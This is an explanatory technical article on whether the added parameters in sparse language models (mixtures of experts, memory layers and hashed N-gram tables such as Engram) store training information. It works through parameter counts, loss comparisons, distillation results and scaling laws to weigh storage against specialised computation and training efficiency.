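# Whether Language Models Store Training Information in Added Parameters

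## What storage, memorisation and computation mean in a language model

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers that the model keeps afterwards and that hold what it has learned. A model with more parameters usually does more arithmetic for each piece of text, but some designs use only a few of their parameters at a time, so they can grow without doing more computation per piece. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) found that such growth improves prediction. One explanation is that the added parameters store information from the training text that the model would otherwise have to work out afresh or do without. Testing this explanation requires careful definitions, because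 "store" and "memorise" can each mean several things.

### The parts of the model

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The loss measures how badly a model predicts tokens. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token, and its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. A loss of 1.7 nats corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 18%.

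Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and passes it through a stack of blocks. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Each block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

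The feed-forward layer matters most here, since it is usually the part that designers multiply when they want more parameters. In simplified form it computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_j \sigma(h \cdot k_j)\, v_j$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, each *k* is a learned pattern to compare it with, σ is a function that suppresses weak matches, and each *v* is a learned vector that the layer adds in proportion to the match. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for looking inside language models, describes this layer both as a transformer of features and as a memory of keys and values. The formula is consistent with both descriptions, so we can't tell from it alone which of these a trained layer is doing. The layer looks like a memory if one *k* responds to "the capital of France" and its *v* pushes the prediction towards "Paris", but it looks like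 computation if hundreds of weak matches combine to work out whether a verb should be plural.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture of experts has many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. A lookup table is a large set of learned vectors from which the model fetches a few per token. In a model with experts or a lookup table, the total parameters (all that the model has) far outnumber the active parameters (those it uses for a given token). For example, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained a mixture of experts with 26.7 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active ones.

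Computation is measured in FLOPs per token, the number of arithmetic operations the model performs to process one token. Each active parameter typically requires one multiplication and one addition, so 3.8 billion active parameters require about 7.6 billion operations, not counting those that attention uses to compare tokens with each other. An expert that the router does not select takes up memory but adds no operations.

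To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the resulting scores into probabilities. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist showed that the same calculation works on hidden states from the middle layers, revealing which tokens would score highest there. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", GPT-2's earlier layers gave the highest score to the ending "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". This projection onto the vocabulary takes little compute and is often readable, but nostalgebraist warned that it shows only some of the information present. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, add that the projection can be a poor proxy for the final prediction, and that observing a hidden state does not by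 itself establish what caused the output.

### Storing an answer and working it out

Suppose a program has to multiply two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It can run a procedure such as long multiplication each time. Or it can keep a table of all the products, which has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, and fetch the one it needs. For ten-digit numbers a table would need about 10<sup>20</sup> entries, nearly all of which nobody would ever look up. The procedure hardly grows by comparison: a hundred one-digit products and some additions. So a table pays only for inputs that recur. (School arithmetic uses both. Pupils learn the one-digit products by heart and apply a procedure to everything else.)

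Text has a similar mix. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> different sequences of three tokens, far too many for a model to store a vector for each. But Cheng and colleagues note that a small fraction of N-grams, which are sequences of N consecutive tokens, accounts for the vast majority of lookups. A table that works well for these common N-grams can therefore be useful even if it works badly for the rest.

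A program can redo a multiplication whenever it needs the answer, but it can't work out a stranger's telephone number, so it has to store it. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) gives a counting argument for how many parameters this kind of storage needs. If each of *n* inputs has an arbitrary yes-or-no label, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible labellings. A model with *W* parameters of *c* bits each can compute at most 2<sup>*cW*</sup> different functions, so it can fit every possible labelling only if *cW* is at least *n*. The number of parameters needed therefore grows in proportion to the amount of arbitrary content, however the model is designed.

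The bound does not require a model to use all those parameters at once. Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a one-layer mixture of experts can hold such labels with far fewer active parameters than a dense model needs, provided the examples greatly outnumber the dimensions of the input vectors. Their proof shows that suitable parameter values exist, but not that training finds them.

### Four things "memorised" can mean

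Researchers classify memorisation in various ways. The survey *SoK* (2023) counts text, facts, ideas, algorithms and writing styles among the things a model can memorise. The question of added parameters requires separating four senses of memorisation, because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The narrowest kind of memorised information is the verbatim passage. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests for it by splitting a training text in two, giving the model the beginning, and checking whether it produces the ending exactly. A model can pass this test without having stored the passage. For example, a model that has learned to count will continue "41, 42, 43" correctly whether or not the string occurred in its training text. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides exact copying into three types.

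Many different sentences can state the same fact, and a model can memorise a text but still answer questions about it poorly. Factual recall tests whether a model knows a fact by asking it a question about the world without supplying a source text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote documents about invented events, so that no model could already know the answers, and mixed them into ordinary web text at 5% of the training samples. Models then answered questions about the events more accurately. When the researchers raised the share to 50% or 100%, the models appeared to memorise the wording with no visible period of generalisation. Question answering improved least when the training text was a structured list of the facts, and more when it was a varied set of documents such as news articles and blog posts. The lists made up a smaller training set, so the models saw them repeated more often,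 which makes it hard to separate the effect of format from that of repetition.

A common local pattern is a name or set phrase, such as "Alexander the Great" or "by the way". After "Alexander the", "Great" is a good guess in almost any context. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' definition of verbatim memorisation includes short common phrases like these. But such phrases occur in so many documents that we can't learn anything about a particular document from a model completing one.

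The remaining sense is an intermediate result that the model keeps to save computation. This result is a vector that later layers use, and it does not appear in the output. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work, in which researchers had a model describe in words its own hidden state for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model described Wales, a country in the United Kingdom. By layer four it described a royal title, and it described Diana herself only at layer six. The model took six layers to assemble a result that is the same every time the phrase occurs. Cheng and colleagues argue that a table entry for the phrase could supply much of this result at once. The example covers only one phrase and relies on descriptions generated by a model, so it illustrates the idea but does not measure how much computation such a table would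 save.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Take two models that spend the same FLOPs per token. One has many more total parameters, and it has the lower loss.

A language model's added parameters may store facts, set phrases and precomputed intermediate results, which the model would use when they are relevant to the current token.

The added parameters may instead hold different computations for different inputs. Fedus and colleagues describe their model as a form of conditional computation, in which the input determines which parts of the model run. One expert might specialise in the syntax of program code and another in French grammar, which are closer to skills than to facts. Each expert does no more arithmetic than the single feed-forward layer of a dense model, but that layer has to handle every kind of text.

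The added parameters may instead mainly make training more efficient. Fedus and colleagues report that models with more experts reach a given loss in fewer training steps. Perhaps the extra parameters make it easier to find a good solution that would fit into a smaller model. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large one, is a direct way to look at this. Fedus and colleagues distilled a mixture of experts with 3.8 billion parameters into a dense model with 223 million that uses the same FLOPs per token. The small model kept 29% of the large one's advantage in loss, so some of the advantage does not need the added parameters once training is over. It is unclear whether the other 71% needs them, because a better distillation recipe might keep more than 29%. The recipe mattered a lot in these experiments. Plain distillation kept only 3%, and first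 copying the large model's non-expert parameters into the small one raised that to 20%.

The explanations are compatible, and all of them may well be partly true of a real model. Taken alone, though, they lead to different predictions.

| | Stored content | Different computations | Efficient training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | Falls most on tokens that depend on particular content from training | Falls broadly, on ordinary tokens too | Falls sooner, but a smaller model catches up with longer training |
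| Kinds of task | Factual recall gains most | Reasoning and reading gain as well | Same gains as any model with the same loss |
| Repeated data | Advantage is larger on content that training repeated | Advantage holds on new text | Repetition helps the smaller model catch up |
| Ablation | Recall collapses, and tasks with a source text survive | Whole kinds of input suffer, whatever the task | Little damage once the rest of the model has readjusted |

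A lower loss at fixed computation is consistent with every column, so it isn't enough to tell which one applies. Training the smaller model for longer is more informative. If the gap in loss then closes, efficiency explains it. If the gap persists, the smaller model lacks something that more training does not supply, which could be room for content or a set of specialised computations.

Storage favours factual recall if the added parameters hold facts. If they hold intermediate results, reasoning could gain as much as recall or more, because layers that no longer have to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales" are free for other work. A gain in reasoning therefore counts against the idea that added parameters hold only facts, but it does not refute storage in general. The efficiency explanation is easier to test by task performance, comparing a model with many added parameters against a dense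 model that has reached the same loss. If one is better at trivia and the other at mathematics, efficiency alone cannot explain the difference.

A model seldom stores what appears only once in its training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call the link between repetition and extractable text the most widely corroborated result in the memorisation literature. Extra parameters should help most when the repeated content exceeds what the smaller model can store. If both models can store all of it, the larger model's advantage should shrink. Comparing results on training text and new text can mislead, because a new article may restate an old fact. A model that stores facts will then do better on the new article too. Only verbatim storage would produce an advantage limited to the training passages.

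Ablation means removing or silencing part of a model to see what it contributed. Because the rest of the model learned to work with that part in place, removing it creates a condition the model never encountered in training, which alone can hurt performance. Cheng and colleagues raise this problem about their own experiment, in which they switched off a lookup table after training. Large damage is therefore weak evidence for storage. Selective damage is better evidence, where factual recall collapses but the model can still answer questions about a passage in its prompt.

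## How to add parameters without adding computation

A language model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token if it can find the few it needs with little computation. In a Switch layer (Fedus et al.), a small learned router picks one expert for each token. A memory layer searches a large table for the entries that best match the hidden state. A hashed N-gram table hashes the last few tokens to get an entry's address, so it needs no search. These designs differ in how much the added parameters could do besides store information, so a gain from one can be stronger evidence of storage than an equal gain from another.

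### Switch layers: picking one expert

Take a layer with *N* experts. The router is a matrix *W<sub>r</sub>* with one row per expert. Multiplying the hidden state *h* by this matrix gives one score, or logit, per expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$r = W_r h, \qquad p_i(h) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j}}$$

The layer runs only the expert with the largest weight, and multiplies that expert's output by the weight:

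$$y = p_{i^*}(h)\, E_{i^*}(h), \qquad i^* = \operatorname{argmax}_i\, p_i(h)$$

The router needs this multiplication in order to learn, even though the layer has already chosen an expert. A tiny change to *W<sub>r</sub>* almost never changes which expert has the largest score, so the choice alone provides no gradient for training the router. The weight does provide one, because it changes smoothly with *W<sub>r</sub>*. If a larger output from expert 7 would have lowered the loss, training raises *p*<sub>7</sub> for similar hidden states, and the router becomes more likely to pick expert 7 for them again. Shazeer and colleagues (2017) had conjectured that a router must send each token to at least two experts so that it can compare them, but Fedus and colleagues found that one is enough.

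Nothing so far stops the router from sending almost every token to the same few experts, in which case the rest would learn very little. So Fedus and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert *i*, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the average of *p<sub>i</sub>* over the batch, and α is 0.01. With four experts and perfectly even routing, *N* times the sum is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If every token goes to expert 1 with an average weight of 0.7, the result is 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8. The fractions *f* come from counting choices, so they have no useful gradient, but the averages *P* do. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering the average weight of the experts that get the most tokens.

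Each expert can also process only a fixed number of tokens per batch, equal to an even share of the tokens times a "capacity factor". With 1,024 tokens, 128 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert can process 10 tokens. Any further tokens routed to that expert skip the layer, and their hidden states pass on unchanged. In Fedus and colleagues' experiments, this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

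With 128 experts, the balancing penalty pushes each one towards processing about 1/128 of all tokens. That is a lot of text, so an expert can't be reserved for a single rare fact. It may well hold rare facts, but it also has to hold whatever else is needed to process its tokens.

### The parameter count of Switch-Base

T5-Base is a dense model with 223 million parameters and 24 feed-forward layers, 12 in the part that processes the input and 12 in the part that generates the output. Switch-Base is a version of T5-Base in which 12 of the 24 layers have 128 experts each.

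The hidden state has 768 numbers, and each feed-forward layer has 2,048 units. In this variant of the layer a unit has three learned vectors of length 768: the *k* and *v* of the simplified formula, plus one more that scales the match. One expert therefore has

$$3 \times 768 \times 2{,}048 = 4{,}718{,}592 \text{ parameters}$$

The dense model already has one feed-forward layer in each of these positions, so going to 128 experts adds 127 of them:

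$$12 \times 127 \times 4{,}718{,}592 \approx 7.19 \text{ billion}$$

Adding the original 223 million parameters gives 7.41 billion, which matches the model's published size of 7.4 billion. The same calculation with 64 experts gives 3.79 billion, the size of the mixture of experts that Fedus and colleagues distilled into a dense model.

Only the router adds arithmetic. For each token, it does 768 × 128 = 98,304 multiplications per sparse layer, about 2% as many as the expert. Switch-Base therefore has 33 times as many parameters as T5-Base but uses essentially the same FLOPs per token.

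Models with equal FLOPs can still run at different speeds. On the same hardware, Fedus and colleagues measured 1,600 examples per second for T5-Base and 1,000 for Switch-Base at a capacity factor of 1. Switch-Base's experts are spread across devices, and sending tokens between devices takes time. Holding FLOPs fixed is a sensible way to study what the extra parameters contribute, but a poor way to judge whether they are worth the money.

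### Memory layers: searching a table with split keys

A memory layer takes the place of a feed-forward layer. It has a table of *N* entries, each with a key *k<sub>j</sub>* and a value *v<sub>j</sub>*, and training sets both. For each token the layer takes a query vector *q* from the hidden state, finds the *m* keys with the largest dot products with *q*, and applies a softmax to those *m* scores. Its output is the weighted sum of the matching values:

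$$y = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } m} s_j\, v_j, \qquad s = \operatorname{softmax}(q \cdot k_j)$$

This closely resembles the simplified formula for a feed-forward layer, but a memory layer has far more entries, and only the few that best match the input contribute to the output.

Finding the best few entries by comparing the query with every key would add too much computation. With a million entries and keys of 1,024 numbers, it would take about a billion multiplications, nearly as many as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters needs to process a token.

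Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, solve this with product keys, a method that they take from Lample and colleagues (2019). The layer keeps two lists of half-keys, each with √*N* members, instead of *N* full keys. Any half-key *a* from the first list and any half-key *b* from the second together make a full key, and each of the *N* possible pairs has its own value vector. The query also splits into halves, *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, and the score of a pair is a sum:

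$$q \cdot k_{(a,b)} = q_1 \cdot a + q_2 \cdot b$$

The *m* best pairs can then only use half-keys that are among the *m* best in their own lists. If a half-key *a* is not among the *m* best in the first list, at least *m* others score higher, and pairing each of them with the same *b* gives at least *m* pairs that score higher than (*a*, *b*). So the layer scores the two short lists, keeps the best *m* half-keys from each, adds the two scores in each of the *m*<sup>2</sup> combinations, and picks the *m* best pairs.

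In most experiments, Berges and colleagues used 1,024 half-keys per list, which give 1,048,576 values. The layer makes 2,048 comparisons between half-length vectors, which take about as much work as 1,024 full-length comparisons. A plain search would make over a million full-length comparisons. Their largest table has 8,192 half-keys per list, 67 million values and 128 billion parameters. It has 64 times as many values as the smaller table, but scoring the lists takes only 8 times as much work, because that work grows with the square root of the number of values.

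Berges and colleagues also changed the layer in ways that affect how to read their results. Three layers at different depths share one table, so the model can consult the same entries at several stages of processing a token. Replacing more than three feed-forward layers made performance worse, which suggests that looking up vectors can't do everything that a feed-forward layer does. And their improved version has a gate:

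$$\text{output} = W_2\,\big(y \odot \operatorname{silu}(W_1 h)\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying number by number, and silu is a smooth function that suppresses negative inputs. The gate rescales each number in the fetched sum according to the hidden state. So the stored values are fixed, but the layer's output also depends on a fair amount of computation around them.

### Engram: looking up the last few tokens

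Cheng and colleagues built a module called Engram that skips the search, because the text itself determines which rows the module reads.

Engram first normalises the tokens. A typical vocabulary has separate entries for "Apple" and for "apple" with a space in front, and a table that kept them separate would have to learn the same content twice. Engram maps such variants to a single number, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.

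It then takes the N-grams that end at the current token. In Cheng and colleagues' model with 26.7 billion parameters, these are the last two tokens and the last three. Each length has eight hash heads, each with its own table. A hash is a fixed formula that scrambles its input into a number within a given range, here the number of a row in the table. Two N-grams can land on the same row in one table, but they seldom do in all eight. The module joins the rows it fetches, 16 in this model, end to end into one vector *e*.

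This vector is the same every time the same tokens come up. "The bank" fetches the same rows in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. So the module compares what it fetched with the hidden state, which by then carries some information about the wider context:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h) \cdot \operatorname{RMSNorm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, W_V e$$

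RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, *d* is the length of the hidden state, and σ is here the logistic function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* are learned matrices. If the fetched content doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0 and the module adds almost nothing. (The original Engram also adds a short convolution, which mixes the result with those of a few earlier positions.)

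The gate is one reason not to put the module at the very start of the model. Before attention, a hidden state contains no information about the surrounding text, so the gate can't use it to check whether the lookup result fits. But if the lookup comes late, the model has already used earlier layers to assemble the phrase. Cheng and colleagues put their two modules at layers 2 and 15.

If each word and the comma in "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one token, the module fetches rows for "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales" at "Wales". The table could therefore supply the royal title at layer 2, whereas the model in the earlier example had it only by layer 4. But "Diana" is four tokens back, outside any three-token key, so the model still has to use attention to get from the title to the person.

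Since the addresses depend only on the tokens, a computer can work them out before the model runs. It can keep the table in ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on a graphics processor, and fetch the rows while the processor works on earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues did this with a table of 100 billion parameters and lost less than 3% in speed. A Switch layer's experts can't be fetched early in the same way, because the router chooses an expert based on the hidden state that reaches that layer.

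### Why fixed vectors are more direct evidence

| | Switch layer | Memory layer | Hashed N-gram table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What chooses the address | A learned router that reads the hidden state | A query from the hidden state, matched against learned keys | The last few tokens, through a fixed formula |
| What the model fetches | A function: a whole feed-forward layer | Fixed vectors, mixed according to how well they match | Fixed vectors, scaled by a gate |
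| Cost of finding it | Grows with the number of experts | Grows with the square root of the number of entries | Does not grow |

How a model finds an entry and what kind of entry it finds are separate choices. PEER, a 2024 design that Berges and colleagues use for comparison, finds entries with product keys, but each entry is a pair of vectors that together act as a very small function. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a design called Lngram, which fetches fixed vectors but computes their addresses from hidden states.

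Each new expert in Switch-Base applies 4.7 million parameters to the hidden state and gives a different output for each input. A gain from adding experts could therefore come from stored content or from specialised computation.

A row in an N-gram table is a list of numbers learned in training. The list is the same whenever its N-gram occurs, and it performs no computation on the hidden state. The computation in the surrounding gate and two matrices stays the same size whether the table has a thousand rows or a billion. If adding rows alone lowers the loss, the contents of those rows must be responsible. In an experiment of this kind, Cheng and colleagues grew a table from about 258,000 entries to 10 million, and the loss fell throughout.

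That does not rule out the efficiency explanation, nor does it reveal whether the rows hold facts, set phrases or intermediate results.

Memory layers are an intermediate case. Their values are also fixed, but the model computes the address from its representation of the context so far, and it can mix the same few values in many different proportions. Part of any gain could therefore come from the addressing. In the gated version, part could also come from the gate, which a comparison with a dense model that has a gate but no table would test.

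If a model with an N-gram table outperforms one without a table, the table's contents may not be the only reason. The module also gives a layer deep in the model a fresh signal about the tokens that came just before. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that such a signal can help by itself. They took trained models and, at each position, averaged the models' own input vectors for the last few tokens. They then added these averages to the hidden states at a few layers, scaling each average by how closely it already matched the hidden state. The method needs no further training or new parameters. Across six models, the average score on ten benchmarks rose by 0.98 to 1.72 points.

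So some of a table's benefit may have nothing to do with storage. But Qu and colleagues' results limit this objection. Their largest gain was 6.56 points, for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (standard deviation 1.8 points over three runs). On PopQA, which asks about facts such as who wrote a little-known novel, no model gained more than 0.30 points, as one would expect from a method that recycles vectors the model already has. If a real table raises PopQA scores by much more than this, recycling is a poor explanation for the gain.

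### Released models with lookup tables

Some downloadable models now include large N-gram tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters in its main part and another 196 billion in Engram tables. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

The expert parameters can be counted the same way as for Switch-Base. The model has 40 layers, each with one expert that runs for every token and 384 others, from which the router picks 6 per token. Each expert has 3 × 5,120 × 2,304 = 35.4 million parameters, so all the experts together have about 545 billion, nearly all of the 552 billion. This model therefore has added parameters in both forms, with 545 billion in functions and 196 billion in fixed vectors.

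The tables belong to two modules, at the second and fifteenth layers. Each module looks up the last two, three and four tokens, with eight hash heads for each length, and each head has a table of about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. For every token the model reads 48 rows, or 12,288 numbers, out of 196 billion. DeepSeek-AI chose these layers to spread memory evenly over the machines during training, so their position is little evidence of where a model most needs stored content.

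Chen and colleagues report that the tables take up 203 gigabytes on disk. That is 40% of the total size of the model's files, although the tables hold only 26% of its parameters, because they use about 8 bits per parameter and the rest of the model averages roughly 4.5. The share of a model that is "memory" therefore depends on whether one counts parameters or bytes.

The other example is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from Alibaba. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that the model has 125 billion parameters, of which it uses 6 billion per token, plus 51 billion in N-gram tables. Its only table layer is Layer 2, so that the model can fetch rows from ordinary memory while the first layer is still computing. The keys are two or three tokens long. Chen and colleagues count 16 hash heads and 320 million rows of 160 numbers each.

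The two developers kept different parts of the original Engram. DeepSeek-AI kept token normalisation but dropped the convolution, because the gain did not justify the added complexity in running the model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the convolution but uses raw tokens, and the Qwen Team found no consistent benefit from normalising them. Both models have hash heads, large tables and a gate, so these parts seem to matter most.

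DeepSeek-AI describes Engram as a way "to decouple memorization from computation". That is the design's purpose, but benchmark scores can't confirm that Engram achieves it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has a new attention mechanism and new training data, and in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next the attention, the optimiser and the connections between layers all changed. Any of these changes could account for an improvement over an earlier model.

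Qu and colleagues list LongCat-Flash-Lite among the models that learn a memory for tokens or N-grams. The Qwen Team cites Google DeepMind (2025) and Google's Gemma Team (2026) for memory based on embeddings, which are learned vectors that a model looks up. It treats N-gram tables as an extension of tables keyed by a single token. A single-token table is much more limited. With Qwen's vocabulary it would have about 250,000 distinct keys, and the model would look up the same content for "the" whether it followed "Alexander" or "by".

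## The first test: does loss fall when only parameters are added?

The simplest test is to train models that differ only in their number of parameters and compare their losses. The number of experts or table rows varies, while the FLOPs per token, the training text and the number of training steps stay the same. If the loss doesn't fall as parameters are added, there is no improvement for stored information to explain.

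This procedure still involves judgement calls, such as choosing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The best rate may change as the number of experts grows, so a rate that suits the dense model can make the sparse ones look worse than they are. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) therefore adjusted the rate for both the number of experts and model size.

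### The Switch Transformer's losses

Fedus and colleagues ran the test on T5-Base in 2021. They removed 15% of the tokens from web text, put markers in the gaps, and trained each model to predict the missing tokens, so their losses can't be compared with those of models that predict the next token. They report negative log perplexity, which is the loss with a minus sign, so their −1.636 is a loss of 1.636 nats.

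| Experts per sparse layer | Total parameters | Loss | Drop from the row above | Drop per doubling of parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (dense) | 223 million | 1.636 | | |
| 16 | 1.1 billion | 1.505 | 0.131 | 0.057 |
| 32 | 2.0 billion | 1.474 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| 64 | 3.8 billion | 1.444 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| 128 | 7.4 billion | 1.432 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 256 | 14.7 billion | 1.427 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

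The loss fell by 0.209 nats in total, which raised the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 19.5% to 24.0%. Most of the drop came from the first 0.9 billion added parameters, which lowered the loss by 0.131 nats. The last 7.3 billion lowered it by 0.005.

Storage could produce this pattern if training fills the available parameters with the most useful content first, because each further addition would then hold rarer content that helps predict fewer tokens. But the balancing penalty spreads tokens evenly across the experts, so with 256 experts, each is trained on only about 1/256 of them. The gains may have run out because each expert was trained on too little text, rather than because nothing useful was left to store.

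### What the comparison holds equal

The 64-expert model needed 60,000 steps to reach the loss that T5-Base reached in 450,000, a speed-up of 7.5 times. In training time on the same hardware, the speed-up was slightly smaller, about 7 times.

Measuring training by steps or by time gives nearly the same result here, but the two can differ because models that do equal arithmetic may need different amounts of communication between devices. A token's hidden state usually has to travel to its expert's device and back. In Switch-Base, that state is 768 numbers of two bytes each, or 1,536 bytes. Each token passes through only 6 of the 12 sparse layers, because half of them process the input and half generate the output. With two trips per layer, that comes to about 18 kilobytes per token in the forward pass alone. The amount does not grow with the number of experts, but the time it takes to send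 depends on the network between the devices. In the speed comparison described earlier, a Switch-Base step took 60% longer than a T5-Base step.

Fedus and colleagues also compared Switch-Base with a larger dense model, which is another way to spend extra resources. T5-Large has 739 million parameters and uses 3.5 times as many FLOPs per token, but Switch-Base reached the same quality 2.5 times faster. The ratio was somewhat smaller in their separate speed benchmark, where Switch-Base took 62.8 hours to reach a loss of 1.50 and T5-Large took 131.1. After 100,000 steps of that benchmark, T5-Large had a slightly lower loss (1.550 against 1.561), so Switch-Base's early lead in elapsed time came from its faster steps. In longer runs, Switch-Base also had the lower loss at an equal number of steps, with 1.370 against 1.402 after 250,000.

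Matching by total parameters reverses the result. After 500,000 steps, the sparse model Switch-Base, with 7.4 billion parameters, had a loss of 1.306. Two dense models, T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) and T5-Large, had losses of 1.095 and 1.350. Switch-Base did a little better than T5-Large, which is a tenth of its size, and far worse than T5-XXL, which is only 1.5 times its size. T5-XXL's training text contained duplicated snippets that made the text easier to predict, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 0.21 nats. T5-XXL also does about 51 times as much arithmetic per sequence as Switch-Base. If loss depended only on how much a model can store, Switch-Base should have come much closer to T5-XXL's loss.

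Active parameters and FLOPs aren't interchangeable, because attention's comparisons between tokens take arithmetic but no parameters. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained more than 670 models on a grid where the ratio of FLOPs to active parameters ran from 7 to 17. Three of their configurations had nearly identical FLOPs per token but ranged from 5.28 to 10.02 billion total parameters. To support a claim that only the parameters changed, a study therefore needs to report FLOPs per token, active parameters and total parameters.

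### Does the dense model catch up?

If added parameters only make training more efficient, a dense model should reach the sparse model's loss when it trains longer. Fedus and colleagues report losses at two points in training for three pairs of models. Each pair has a dense model and a sparse model that use the same FLOPs per token, but the sparse model has 33 to 36 times as many parameters.

| Dense and sparse model | Total parameters | Gap after 250,000 steps | Gap after 500,000 steps |
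| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Base, Switch-Base | 0.22 and 7.4 billion | 0.229 | 0.250 |
| T5-Large, Switch-Large | 0.74 and 26 billion | 0.154 | 0.173 |
| T5-XXL, Switch-XXL | 11 and 395 billion | 0.061 | 0.087 |

All three gaps grew. T5-Base improved by 0.043 nats over the second half of this training. If each further doubling of training brought the same improvement, it would need nearly six more doublings to reach the loss that Switch-Base already had. This is fairly strong evidence that the efficiency explanation is incomplete, although nobody ran the dense models long enough to find out where their loss would have leveled off.

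Distillation gives the small model a better teacher instead of more time. As the first section described, a dense student with 223 million parameters kept 29% of the advantage of a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher. Fedus and colleagues repeated this with other teachers:

| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's loss | Student's loss | Share of the gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 billion | 1.505 | 1.587 | 37% |
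| 7.4 billion | 1.432 | 1.582 | 27% |
| 14.7 billion | 1.427 | 1.578 | 28% |

The students all reached nearly the same loss. From the smallest teacher to the largest, the teacher's loss fell by 0.078 nats and the student's by only 0.009. This fits storage well, since a student of fixed size would have room for only a limited amount of what a teacher holds. It also fits specialised computation, because the student has one feed-forward layer where the teacher has up to 256 experts, and their separate functions would be hard to reproduce in that layer even if the experts contained no facts. The distillation recipe may also be unable to transfer more.

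Another result makes it less likely that the student lost only facts. The researchers distilled a 7.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks in which most questions are about text supplied with them. The student kept 2.0 points of the teacher's 6.7-point advantage, again about 30%. Facts matter less on these tasks, so we would expect the student to keep a larger share if it had lost only facts.

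### Scaling laws for models with experts

The gaps in the earlier table also shrink as the models get larger, from 0.250 nats to 0.087. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, studied this systematically. They trained 168 models, in six base sizes and with up to 512 experts, and fitted a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts loss from size:

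$$\log L = a \log N + b \log \hat{E} + c \log N \log \hat{E} + d$$

Here *N* is the number of active parameters, and *Ê* is an adjusted count of experts that levels off at a maximum to account for diminishing returns. As experts are added, log *L* changes with slope *b* + *c* log *N*. In the fits *b* is negative, so experts help, and *c* is positive, so they help less as the base model grows. A version without the *c* term mispredicted some losses by more than 0.2 nats, mainly by predicting too low a loss for large models with many experts. The formula implies that experts stop helping once the base model exceeds some size.

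That limit probably arose largely because Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, so their larger models had less text per parameter. Ludziejewski and colleagues varied the amount of text as well, across more than 280 models. Their fitted law implies that more experts always lower the loss for a given training budget, provided that the designer also adjusts the active parameters and the amount of text.

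One of the three routing methods that Clark and colleagues compared uses a fixed rule. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick an expert, so the word "bank" goes to the same expert in every context. This method lowered the loss at every model size they tried, though less than learned routing did. A good part of the gain therefore does not need a router that recognises syntax or subject matter. However, the experts are still functions, and one that always receives the same few hundred tokens can learn a computation for them as well as facts about them.

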